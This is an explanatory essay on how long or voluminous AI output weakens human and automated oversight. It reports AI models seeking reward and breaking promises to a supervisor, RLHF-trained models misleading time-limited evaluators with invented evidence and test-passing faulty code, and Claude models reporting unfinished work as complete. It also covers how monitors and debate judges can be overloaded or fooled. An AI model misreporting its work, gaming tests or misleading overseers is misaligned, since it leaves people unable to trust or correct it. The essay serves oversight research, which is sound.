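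Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 measured an improvement in the answers produced after the correction but didn't track enough other biases. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of those answers.

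They propose running a short round of training or selection with the corrected reward, using at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in confidence and flattery along with length and quality. Developers can still rule out only the substitutes they thought to measure.

### Habit and strategy

A model could acquire any of these tendencies without any internal representation of its grader. If padded answers earned higher rewards, training would make them more common, and the model might then pad every answer. A strategic model would instead adjust the length of its answers to what it believed about the reader. The difference matters to an overseer because habitual padding should look much the same in every answer, while strategic padding might appear only when it helps the model get something past a check.

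Researchers have begun to test for such strategies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training or a monitor during deployment.

The researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believes about its grader and OpenAI's leadership. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership values honesty. The other set swaps the two. The researchers then give both copies the same task, so any difference in behaviour comes from those beliefs. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might recognise a test and act for the tester's benefit.

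Højmark and colleagues tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
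| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tasks, the later versions also sided more often with the grader over users or developers on style, such as which quotation marks to use. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the same training, so the later versions had not just become easier to influence in general.

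The trend varied between tasks, and the tested versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have affected the results in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so often.

*Physics of RL* offers an explanation of why reward-seeking might spread. It uses a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In the model, reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. With enough variety, it dominates by the end of training even if it was very rare at the start.

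Suppose, as a simplification, that a model practises 1,000 times, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and that each success with an approach raises the odds of using it again by 1 percent. A trick that works on only one kind of task succeeds ten times, so its odds grow by about 10 percent. Working out what the grader rewards could succeed all 1,000 times, which would multiply its odds by about 21,000.

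Whether this applies to length depends on how much graders differ. If every grader scored long answers higher, a model could simply learn to pad every answer. But in Soumik's test, Llama rewarded filler and Claude, if anything, did not. A model trained with several such judges might score higher by working out which kind was grading it, so using a variety of judges to cancel out their biases could encourage the model to identify the judge.

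Neither source establishes that models choose the length of their answers strategically, so that remains speculation. The main tests by Højmark and colleagues concern promises and coding style, and the toy model is about training in general. A model that wrote longer answers for a grader who liked length would not necessarily be hiding anything.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could combine the method of Højmark and colleagues with the test for obfuscation used on companies, which checks whether disclosure varies with the incentive to hide. They would train one copy of a model on documents describing a monitor that reads every report in full, and another copy on matching documents about a monitor that reads only 500 words chosen at random. Both copies would do the same programming tasks and report on their work. Half of the tasks would contain a fault that the model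 had noticed and the monitor would act against.

The possible explanations predict different report lengths, shown here with invented word counts:

| Explanation | No fault, full reading | No fault, partial reading | Fault, full reading | Fault, partial reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Faults take explaining | 400 | 400 | 550 | 550 |
| Concealment | 400 | 400 | 400 | 900 |

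The researchers would measure how much longer reports on faulty work become when only part of each report is read, then subtract the same difference for work without a fault. The result would be zero under the first two explanations and 500 words under concealment. They would also teach two more copies of the model that the grader likes long reports or short ones, to test whether the model adjusts its length just to please the grader.

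Training could also produce a habit that looks the same in the table as honest explanation. If graders often missed faults in long reports, the model might learn to write more whenever there was a fault, whatever it believed about the monitor. The researchers would have to read the extra 150 words to find out whether they explained the fault or distracted from it.

A result of zero wouldn't rule out a problem with the model either, because the model could mention the fault in one vague clause near the end of a 400-word report. The researchers should therefore record where and how plainly each report mentions the fault, and test whether a reader who has time for only part of the report finds it.

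## People checking AI work under time limits

A model can win a hurried reviewer's approval by being right or by making its mistakes hard to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these a model learns when developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train it to win approval.

The experiment used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve set problems. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten students who knew Python to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups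 earned more for correct judgments.

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
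| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, false approvals rose much less, so the flawed reward seems to have been responsible.

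### What misled the evaluators

On the story questions, the trained model was better at inventing evidence, quoting selectively and sticking to one line of argument. The untrained model sometimes argued for one option and then for the other, which gave it away. A short argument can contain this kind of persuasive wording as easily as a long one.

In this task, it was the story's length that mattered. At 250 words a minute, a story of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so a reader with three minutes could read at most a fifth of it and had little chance of noticing a misleading quotation. More readers also became fully confident that wrong answers were right, much like the overconfident receivers in the number game.

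The programs misled people in a different way. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including new ones the evaluators made up.

A short program can also get an evaluator's approval despite being wrong. Suppose a one-line program labels every year divisible by four a leap year. It will pass tests on 2023 and 2024 but wrongly label 1900 a leap year, so an evaluator who tries only recent years will approve it.

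The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on the tests they wrote. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's version passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the untrained model's. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the other failed the first one.

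This is close to obfuscation by complexity, but the programs had to be short. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll pointed out in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training code capped them at 384 tokens. They suggested that the cap may have pushed the model towards denser code, because it risked a lower score if a program was cut off. If so, the limit on length made the programs harder to check.

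### A failed replication

Chandna and colleagues found a more serious problem with the story questions. The training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. GPT-4o classified almost nine in ten of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to settle the question. The reward model received no part of the story. Because the model being trained could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check its answers, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

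They reran the version with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model, showing both models the full story, and asking for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

In their summary, they attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove that decline. The original result looks fragile, though it isn't clear which change mattered.

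Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply printed with the online version of *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They wrote that people with limited time can't check long articles either, and that a reward model that isn't given the story imitates such people. They had not rewarded deception or trained the model on examples of it. Their defense has some force, since their own evaluators could read only part of each story. But a model that writes about a document has normally been given the document, and theirs mostly had not been.

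The critics didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, so the increases in false approvals still measure what this particular training did, but they are poor evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

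### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Wen's evaluators couldn't question the model, but a later study looked at people who could. Researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse an imaginary company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment (Dylan Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*). Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number as 244, perhaps because only 72 of a larger group tried to validate the answers.

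The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's responses. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and other supporting information. If she persisted, it apologised, flattered her and assured her of its efforts, but kept to its conclusion. When she challenged it further, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals to its own credibility.

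Only the first response concerns verbosity. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* describes large volumes of data and analysis that users hadn't requested and that could overwhelm them. Suppose a consultant questions one figure and the reply contains five new ones. If each takes three minutes to check, her question has added 15 minutes of work, and the next question may add more. Checking the original figure against the company's accounts would not have given her more figures to check, and Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat.

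Neither article reports how much of GPT-4's defence was added material, or how often it changed a consultant's mind. The apologies and flattery in the later responses might have been just as persuasive in two sentences.

The design also can't show why GPT-4 responded as it did. Justifying an answer takes more text, and a model whose training rewarded long answers would write a lot of it. To detect concealment, the researchers would have needed to compare GPT-4's responses to the same challenge when its recommendation was sound and when it was faulty.

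Consultants who pushed harder got a stronger defence of the AI's answers, but this doesn't show that pushing harder caused it. They may have pushed harder because the answers were worse or the question was difficult.

The classification is also open to doubt, because the researchers counted apologies, visible calculations and agreement with the user as forms of persuasion. An honest analyst asked to check her work would also show her calculations and apologise for errors, so it is hard to see what GPT-4 could have written that would not count. The education writer Stephen Downes similarly objected that models imitate how people respond when told to validate their answers. He also doubted that the task had a correct answer, and noted that the model dated from 2023.

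### Twice as much code to review

Reviewers can be overloaded even when nobody is arguing with them. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

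Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers by then, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Over the same study, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers covered 84 percent by the end, up from 19. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work:

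| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Together, the reviewers commented on more changes than before, but there were also more reviewers, and the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. The number of changes without any human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245. This is what we would expect if careful reading takes a fixed amount of time and approving takes almost none.

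The problem in this case arose without anyone needing a reason to hide anything. The developers were responding to a public target, and He and colleagues found no sign that the developers split their work into smaller pieces to reach it. The number of changes mattered as well as their length. A reviewer with time for 60 pages can no more read sixty 10-page reports than one 600-page report, and halving the length of each report would still leave her with 300 pages.

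Other evidence suggests the company was not unusual. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the volume and size of AI-assisted changes led to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of changes that showed traces of AI than of other changes. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

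### Why the revert rate says so little

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If reviewers had begun to let bad code through, that share might have risen, so the researchers took the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warned that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

A developer can reverse a faulty change only after somebody has noticed the fault. The revert rate therefore depends on how many faults there are and on how many people find, and less review could increase the first while reducing the second. Some invented numbers show how a constant rate can fit opposite outcomes:

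| | Changes | Faulty | Reverted | Revert rate | Faults left in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 2% | 10 |
| After, if quality falls | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 2% | 40 |
| After, if quality improves | 2,000 | 45 | 40 | 2% | 5 |

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose an estimated 2.6-fold per developer, while pull requests of all kinds rose an estimated 1.8-fold. The faster rise in bug fixes could be a warning, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with new faults from AI-written code or with old ones that developers finally had time for. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

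A better test would be to have experienced engineers examine a random sample of the unread changes with no deadline, and then compare the number of faults with the number in a similar sample from before the target. Lawyers estimate what a document search has missed in much the same way.

### The price of staying alert

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may read carelessly if she expects to find no errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this problem gets worse as AI improves, according to a summary by the school. When errors are rare but expensive, a company has to pay people to keep checking work that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them careful rises sharply as errors become rarer.

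A simple calculation, not taken from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose carefully checking an AI system's report takes a reviewer $5 worth of effort. Her employer can't see how carefully she reads, and learns of an error only if she misses it and it does damage. The employer therefore pays her a premium for each report, which she loses if an error she missed does damage.

A reviewer who skips a check risks losing her premium if the report contains an error. If checking costs her $5 and one report in ten contains an error, the premium must be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile, because 0.1 × $50 = $5. If the AI improves until only one report in a thousand contains an error, the premium must be at least $5,000.

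If a missed error costs the company $1 million, checking the better system's reports saves an average of $1,000 per report. That is 200 times the cost of the reviewer's effort but only a fifth of the premium, so the company does better to skip the checks and accept an occasional $1 million loss. Bastani and Cachon mention this as one rational response. Another is to choose a less reliable system because it keeps people attentive.

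In this calculation, the premium is the cost of checking divided by the error rate. If the reports become twice as long and take twice as much effort to check, the premium doubles, to $10,000 for the better system. Padding therefore damages oversight most when errors are already rare, even if the padding is only a habit.

The employer could lower the required premium to about $100 by planting a known error in one of every 20 reports, provided the reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones. Bastani and Cachon prefer systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Their argument is about incentives, and Wharton's summary cites no measurements of how closely real reviewers read.

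### Work that looks finished

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what had gone wrong on large tasks that were hard to check. This is a practitioner's account with no control group, but it includes detail that surveys and company records lack.

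The reports often contained a long list of everything the model had done, sometimes with checkmarks. Greenblatt thought these lists were fairly uninformative but strongly implied that the work was complete. A limitations section might mention a missing part without making clear that the model had simply skipped it.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different method of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model reported that it had kept the old versions for "backward compatibility", which was true but hid that it hadn't converted the program. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

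Another time, he had a model combine several attempts at a problem and describe how they differed. One attempt had scored well by cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the description, but the model didn't point it out until he asked.

These reports resemble the proxy statements in the buried facts cases, where the company disclosed the fact but shareholders were unlikely to notice it. A long list of completed work makes a vague admission easier to miss, but the main fault is what the reports emphasize. A three-line report that mentioned backward compatibility but not the failure would have misled him just as much.

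Greenblatt suspected that training had rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that graders couldn't easily check. He didn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work. He also warned that his use of the models was unusual, because he gave them very hard tasks and left them unsupervised for long periods. He expected people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. He didn't compare the models' reports on unfinished work with their reports on similar work they had completed, so we can't tell from his account whether they wrote more when the work was unfinished.

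Some users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less capable on loosely specified tasks. Anthropic described its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt was sceptical, partly because the company's reports on the two earlier models had also led him to expect better behaviour than he saw. But he thought there was about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year.

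His direct questions worked well, but he had to suspect a problem before he could ask about it. For unsupervised work, he made the models go through a checklist before stopping and had other AIs review the results. This mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but it slowed the models down and created new bloat.

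## Automated monitors reading long plans and records

Greenblatt had other AIs check work that he couldn't supervise himself. The blogger miclchen describes the same approach on a far larger scale in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. Over five months, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of records of a developer's internal coding agents, and only the problematic ones went to people. Such a monitor can read far more than any human team, but it can still misjudge the records.

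### Two error rates

A monitor's catch rate is the share of faulty plans it rejects, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound plans it rejects. The catch rate means little on its own, because a monitor could catch every faulty plan by rejecting all plans.

Suppose a monitor rejects 80 of 100 faulty plans and 20 of 100 sound ones. Its developer then changes it to also reject a random half of the plans it would have approved. It now rejects 90 of the faulty plans and 60 of the sound ones. The catch rate has risen by ten points, although random rejection adds no information. Informedness, the difference between the two rejection rates, has fallen from 60 points to 30, on a scale where guessing scores zero and perfect separation scores 100.

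False rejections also take up people's time. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of ten million acceptable records, people have 100,000 extra records to read.

### One wrong action in a sound plan

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested how both rates change with the number of planned actions a monitor reviews at once. Developers have a reason to group many actions together, because every call to the monitor repeats the same instructions and background. In this study, reviewing eight actions at a time took about 217 tokens per action, compared with 463 for two at a time.

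The researchers started with correct plans for two kinds of agent, one handling retail customers' orders and one working across several apps. In each plan they replaced one action with a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The monitor judged the faulty and correct versions in separate calls. In each call it reviewed 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions, and the one that differed always came last. Its instructions allowed it to reject a plan only for a specific fault, not for missing information.

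Six language models took the monitor's role. The table gives two models' results on the retail plans.

| Actions reviewed | Llama 3.3 70B: faulty rejected | Sound rejected | Difference | Claude Opus 4.8: faulty rejected | Sound rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.3 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.1 | 100% | 19.4% | 80.6 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 34.7 | 100% | 32.3% | 67.7 |
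| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 10.9 | 100% | 74.2% | 25.8 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Llama's catch rate was highest when it reviewed eight actions at a time, but it then also rejected 29 of the 31 sound plans, so a developer who looked only at catch rate would choose the wrong setting. For both kinds of agent, all six models were best at telling faulty plans from sound ones when they reviewed one or two actions. The decline was milder for the app agent, where Claude's difference fell from 65.8 points to 28.9.

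Setting a higher bar for rejection would only partly solve the problem. The researchers asked the monitors how likely each plan was to contain an error. When Claude reviewed one retail action, it almost always rated a faulty plan as more likely to contain an error than a sound one. With eight actions, it did so about 79 percent of the time.

Much of the decline came from missing information. Suppose an agent looks up an order and then exchanges one of the items. A monitor that reviews only the exchange can check the item number against the lookup result, but a monitor that has to approve both actions before either runs has no result to check. When Han and colleagues gave Llama the missing results, its false rejection rate for eight retail actions fell from 93.5 to 29.0 percent, and the difference between its two rates rose from 3.5 to 49.0 points. For the app agent, supplying the results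 removed only 38 percent of the rise in false rejections, perhaps because many of its actions return no text.

The study tests how much a monitor should approve at once, not the effect of verbosity. The monitor read less text when it reviewed more actions, because the results missing from its input were longer than the actions. The median input fell from 4,927 tokens for one action to 3,264 for eight.

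A side experiment comes closer to testing verbosity. The researchers padded the eight-action inputs with inert text until they were as long as the one-action inputs, and Llama still rejected 96.8 percent of sound plans. Padding the one-action inputs cut false rejections from 41.9 to 22.6 percent, and the researchers did not try to explain the drop. However, they labelled the padding as filler, which a writer trying to hide something wouldn't do.

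The false rejection rates are probably too high for ordinary use. Llama rejected 27.7 percent of an agent's own drafts of eight correct actions, because the agent had already run the lookups the drafts depended on.

The catch rates may also be too high, since the error always came last. When the researchers moved it to the fourth of eight actions, Llama's catch rate fell to 88 percent. The smallest monitor, Qwen2.5 14B, caught only 24 percent of errors there, though it had caught every error that came last.

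### Reading accuracy and input length

Language models also tend to overlook the middle of a text in ordinary reading tasks. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers, and two other models. All three made least use of evidence near the middle. On one benchmark, Jev's accuracy was 93.5 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 percent on inputs of around 20,000.

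Accuracy falls further with much longer inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 11 models' answers about documents of different lengths. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points when length increased from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The most robust model's accuracy fell by 11 points. Accuracy fell fastest on questions that required combining information, which overseers often need to do, for example to connect a loan with the condition for its repayment.

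Agents also struggle with long inputs. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed more than 70 percent of tasks when the description of their working environment was 8,000 tokens long, but success rates dropped quickly as it grew. *CL-bench* (2026) found that letting models reason for longer helped most on long inputs, though accuracy still declined as inputs got longer.

Task difficulty matters as well as length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the basic tasks, but all did much worse as the tasks got harder. A model that can find one sentence in a long record may therefore still fail to judge whether the whole record is sound.

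Researchers disagree about whether length itself causes the losses. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell by 13.9 to 85 percent on longer inputs even when models could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or hid it from the model.

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that when a model has to find a fact, the content of the surrounding text matters more than its length. Five small models had to recall a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a longer text. With up to 32,000 tokens of random words, numbers or repeated sentences around it, one model answered at least 96 percent of questions correctly. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences about secret codes, that model's accuracy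 fell to between 11 and 21 percent.

Almost all the damage came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. The text didn't indicate which code was right, so a careful person would also have had to guess. The result is weak evidence that the models read badly, but it suggests that a writer can do more harm with a few contradictory statements than with pages of neutral filler.

Liu also found that accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden from the model, but didn't fall when the filler was left visible. The earlier test with hidden text may therefore have measured a side effect of hiding it. But Liu's results don't rule out length as a cause, because 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one model's score on a multiple-choice test from 59.1 to 36.0 percent.

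### When longer reasoning helps the monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell from this text that a change to the prompt had altered the answer. They found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites this finding as a reason for running its models at high reasoning effort.

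A likely explanation is that longer text gives a problem more chances to show. If each 100 words of reasoning had a 5 percent chance of mentioning what really influenced the answer, the chance of at least one mention would be about 10 percent in 200 words and 64 percent in 2,000. A monitor that reads everything would benefit from the longer text, but a person with time for only 200 words would still have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a mention, however much the model wrote.

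Training a model to reason more briefly does not always make it harder to monitor, which suggests that length itself is not what helps. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1, counting both the influences it detected and its false alarms. Some influences were information about a user's views, such as that the user leans left, which a model can mention in one short sentence. For these, the score never fell by more than 0.08, even though some of the reasoning was 70 percent shorter.

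The results were worse for medical questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three under the strictest length target lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the hint. Some mentioned the colleagues only as agreeing with a medical argument, which gave the monitor no sign that their opinion had decided the answer.

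The number of words did not explain these losses. One model with a score of 0.49 wrote longer reasoning than another with a score of 0.83. How much of its usual reasoning a model had lost in training mattered more. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing a small model longer responses during training made it harder to monitor in most subjects, possibly because the extra text was repetitive.

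Whether added text helps an overseer depends largely on who controls its content. When a model reasons at length to solve a problem, the extra text is part of the work and can reveal how the model reached its answer. The writer of a company filing or an agent's final report chooses what to add, and can add pages that reveal nothing. This would explain why long reasoning can be easier to monitor, while long reports are often harder to check.

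Reasoning could lose this advantage if developers rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor approves of. Training would then favour text that satisfies the monitor, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, advises developers to keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training.

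### Records that nobody has time to read

*Loss of Oversight* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight of AI could get worse. It warns mainly about losing readable evidence, not about having too much of it. For example, future models may reason in internal states that people can't read, and current models increasingly detect tests.

Volume is a more indirect concern. In a summary of the report, Taylor notes that AI systems increasingly monitor other AI systems' reasoning. The report recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour, which gives overseers even more material to review. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. It would be useful to track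 how often monitors catch problems, and how often they wrongly reject acceptable records, at different record lengths.

Other researchers at the institute, working with Meridian Labs, point out in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) that reviewers' time can't grow in proportion to the volume of agent records. Their open-source program, also called Transect, numbers an agent's outputs in order and places other events, such as messages from people and the launch of helper agents, on the same timeline. Language models then label what the agent was doing at each point, using categories that the reviewers define. Each label links to the original passage, so a reviewer can check it without searching the whole record.

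The researchers tried Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to do a machine-learning study and write a paper. The agent launched helpers 79 times, and the run generated about 13 million tokens. If four tokens make three words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work, to read them all.

Transect showed that reviewing and writing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". That suggests the agent spent little effort on new ideas, but each output could have only one main label, so the count may miss ideas that came up during other work.

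The labels could also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times and gave 82 percent of them the same label every time, but a model can repeat a mistake. It was also labelling the work of another copy of itself, so both may miss the same things. Pilditch and colleagues warn that such tools risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Transect can have another model recheck doubtful labels and a random selection of the rest, much as lawyers sample the documents they have set aside. The team tested Transect on a single run and did not measure whether reviewers who use it find more problems.

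Some checks rely less on a model's judgement. The researchers looked up the references in the agent's paper in three public databases and could not confirm 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A reviewer with little time could check those 18 first, although a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

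## Long arguments in AI debate

A monitor that reads an agent's record has to find any fault on its own. In a debate, a second AI system helps the overseer because it wins by exposing the fault. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in a zero-sum game before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

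Suppose an AI system defends a plan with an argument of 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and one step is false. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding the false one. If an honest opponent knows which step is false and points it out, the judge has to check only that step, even if the argument has 10,000 steps.

The opponent can also narrow the search gradually. The first debater states what she has established after step 50, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They keep halving the part with the error until one step is left, which takes at most seven rounds. An argument of a million steps would take 20 rounds.

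In competitive human debate, speakers lose credit for every argument they fail to answer, so raising many arguments can help them win. Irving and colleagues propose letting an AI debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested a simple version of debate with a program that recognised handwritten digits but could see only six pixels of each image. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the program was right 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels, it picked the honest debater 88.9 percent of the time. However, the dishonest debater could only choose which pixels to reveal and could not make them up.

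### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes these experiments as small-scale and mainly about simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words, and the researchers changed the rules to prevent this. They had no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can say which step fails.

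A debater can make the flaw in an argument for a false claim hard to locate by picking a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false. She argues that the statement is true and that it implies her claim. Suppose she has to defend the false claim that a company can pay its debts, and she picks the statement that its Brazilian subsidiary made a profit. She argues that the subsidiary made a profit, and that if it did, the company can pay its debts. At least one of these steps must be false, but an opponent who knows only that the company can't pay its debts can't tell which.

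The debater then splits each step the same way, reaching 128 steps after seven rounds. Barnes and Christiano showed that in a version written in formal logic, exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them. The opponent can no longer say which half contains the error, so the judge must again check steps at random. Unlike a company that buries a fact in a footnote, this debater can hide an error that she couldn't find herself.

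A sound argument and a flawed one can look the same to the judge. Suppose she thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. She checks five random steps and finds them all correct. Every sound argument would pass this check, but so would 95 percent of the flawed ones, so the chance that this one is sound rises only from 50 to 51 percent.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that nobody knows how to factor, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some size and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge might see that the quick test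 is much easier to verify. They found their physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones, but according to a reply under their post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Why a ban on long arguments would not work

A judge could refuse to accept any long argument that a single error would destroy, but this would also rule out honest ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics answers, one had already reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a single step, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. Even if a judge were 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them were right would be only 37 percent.

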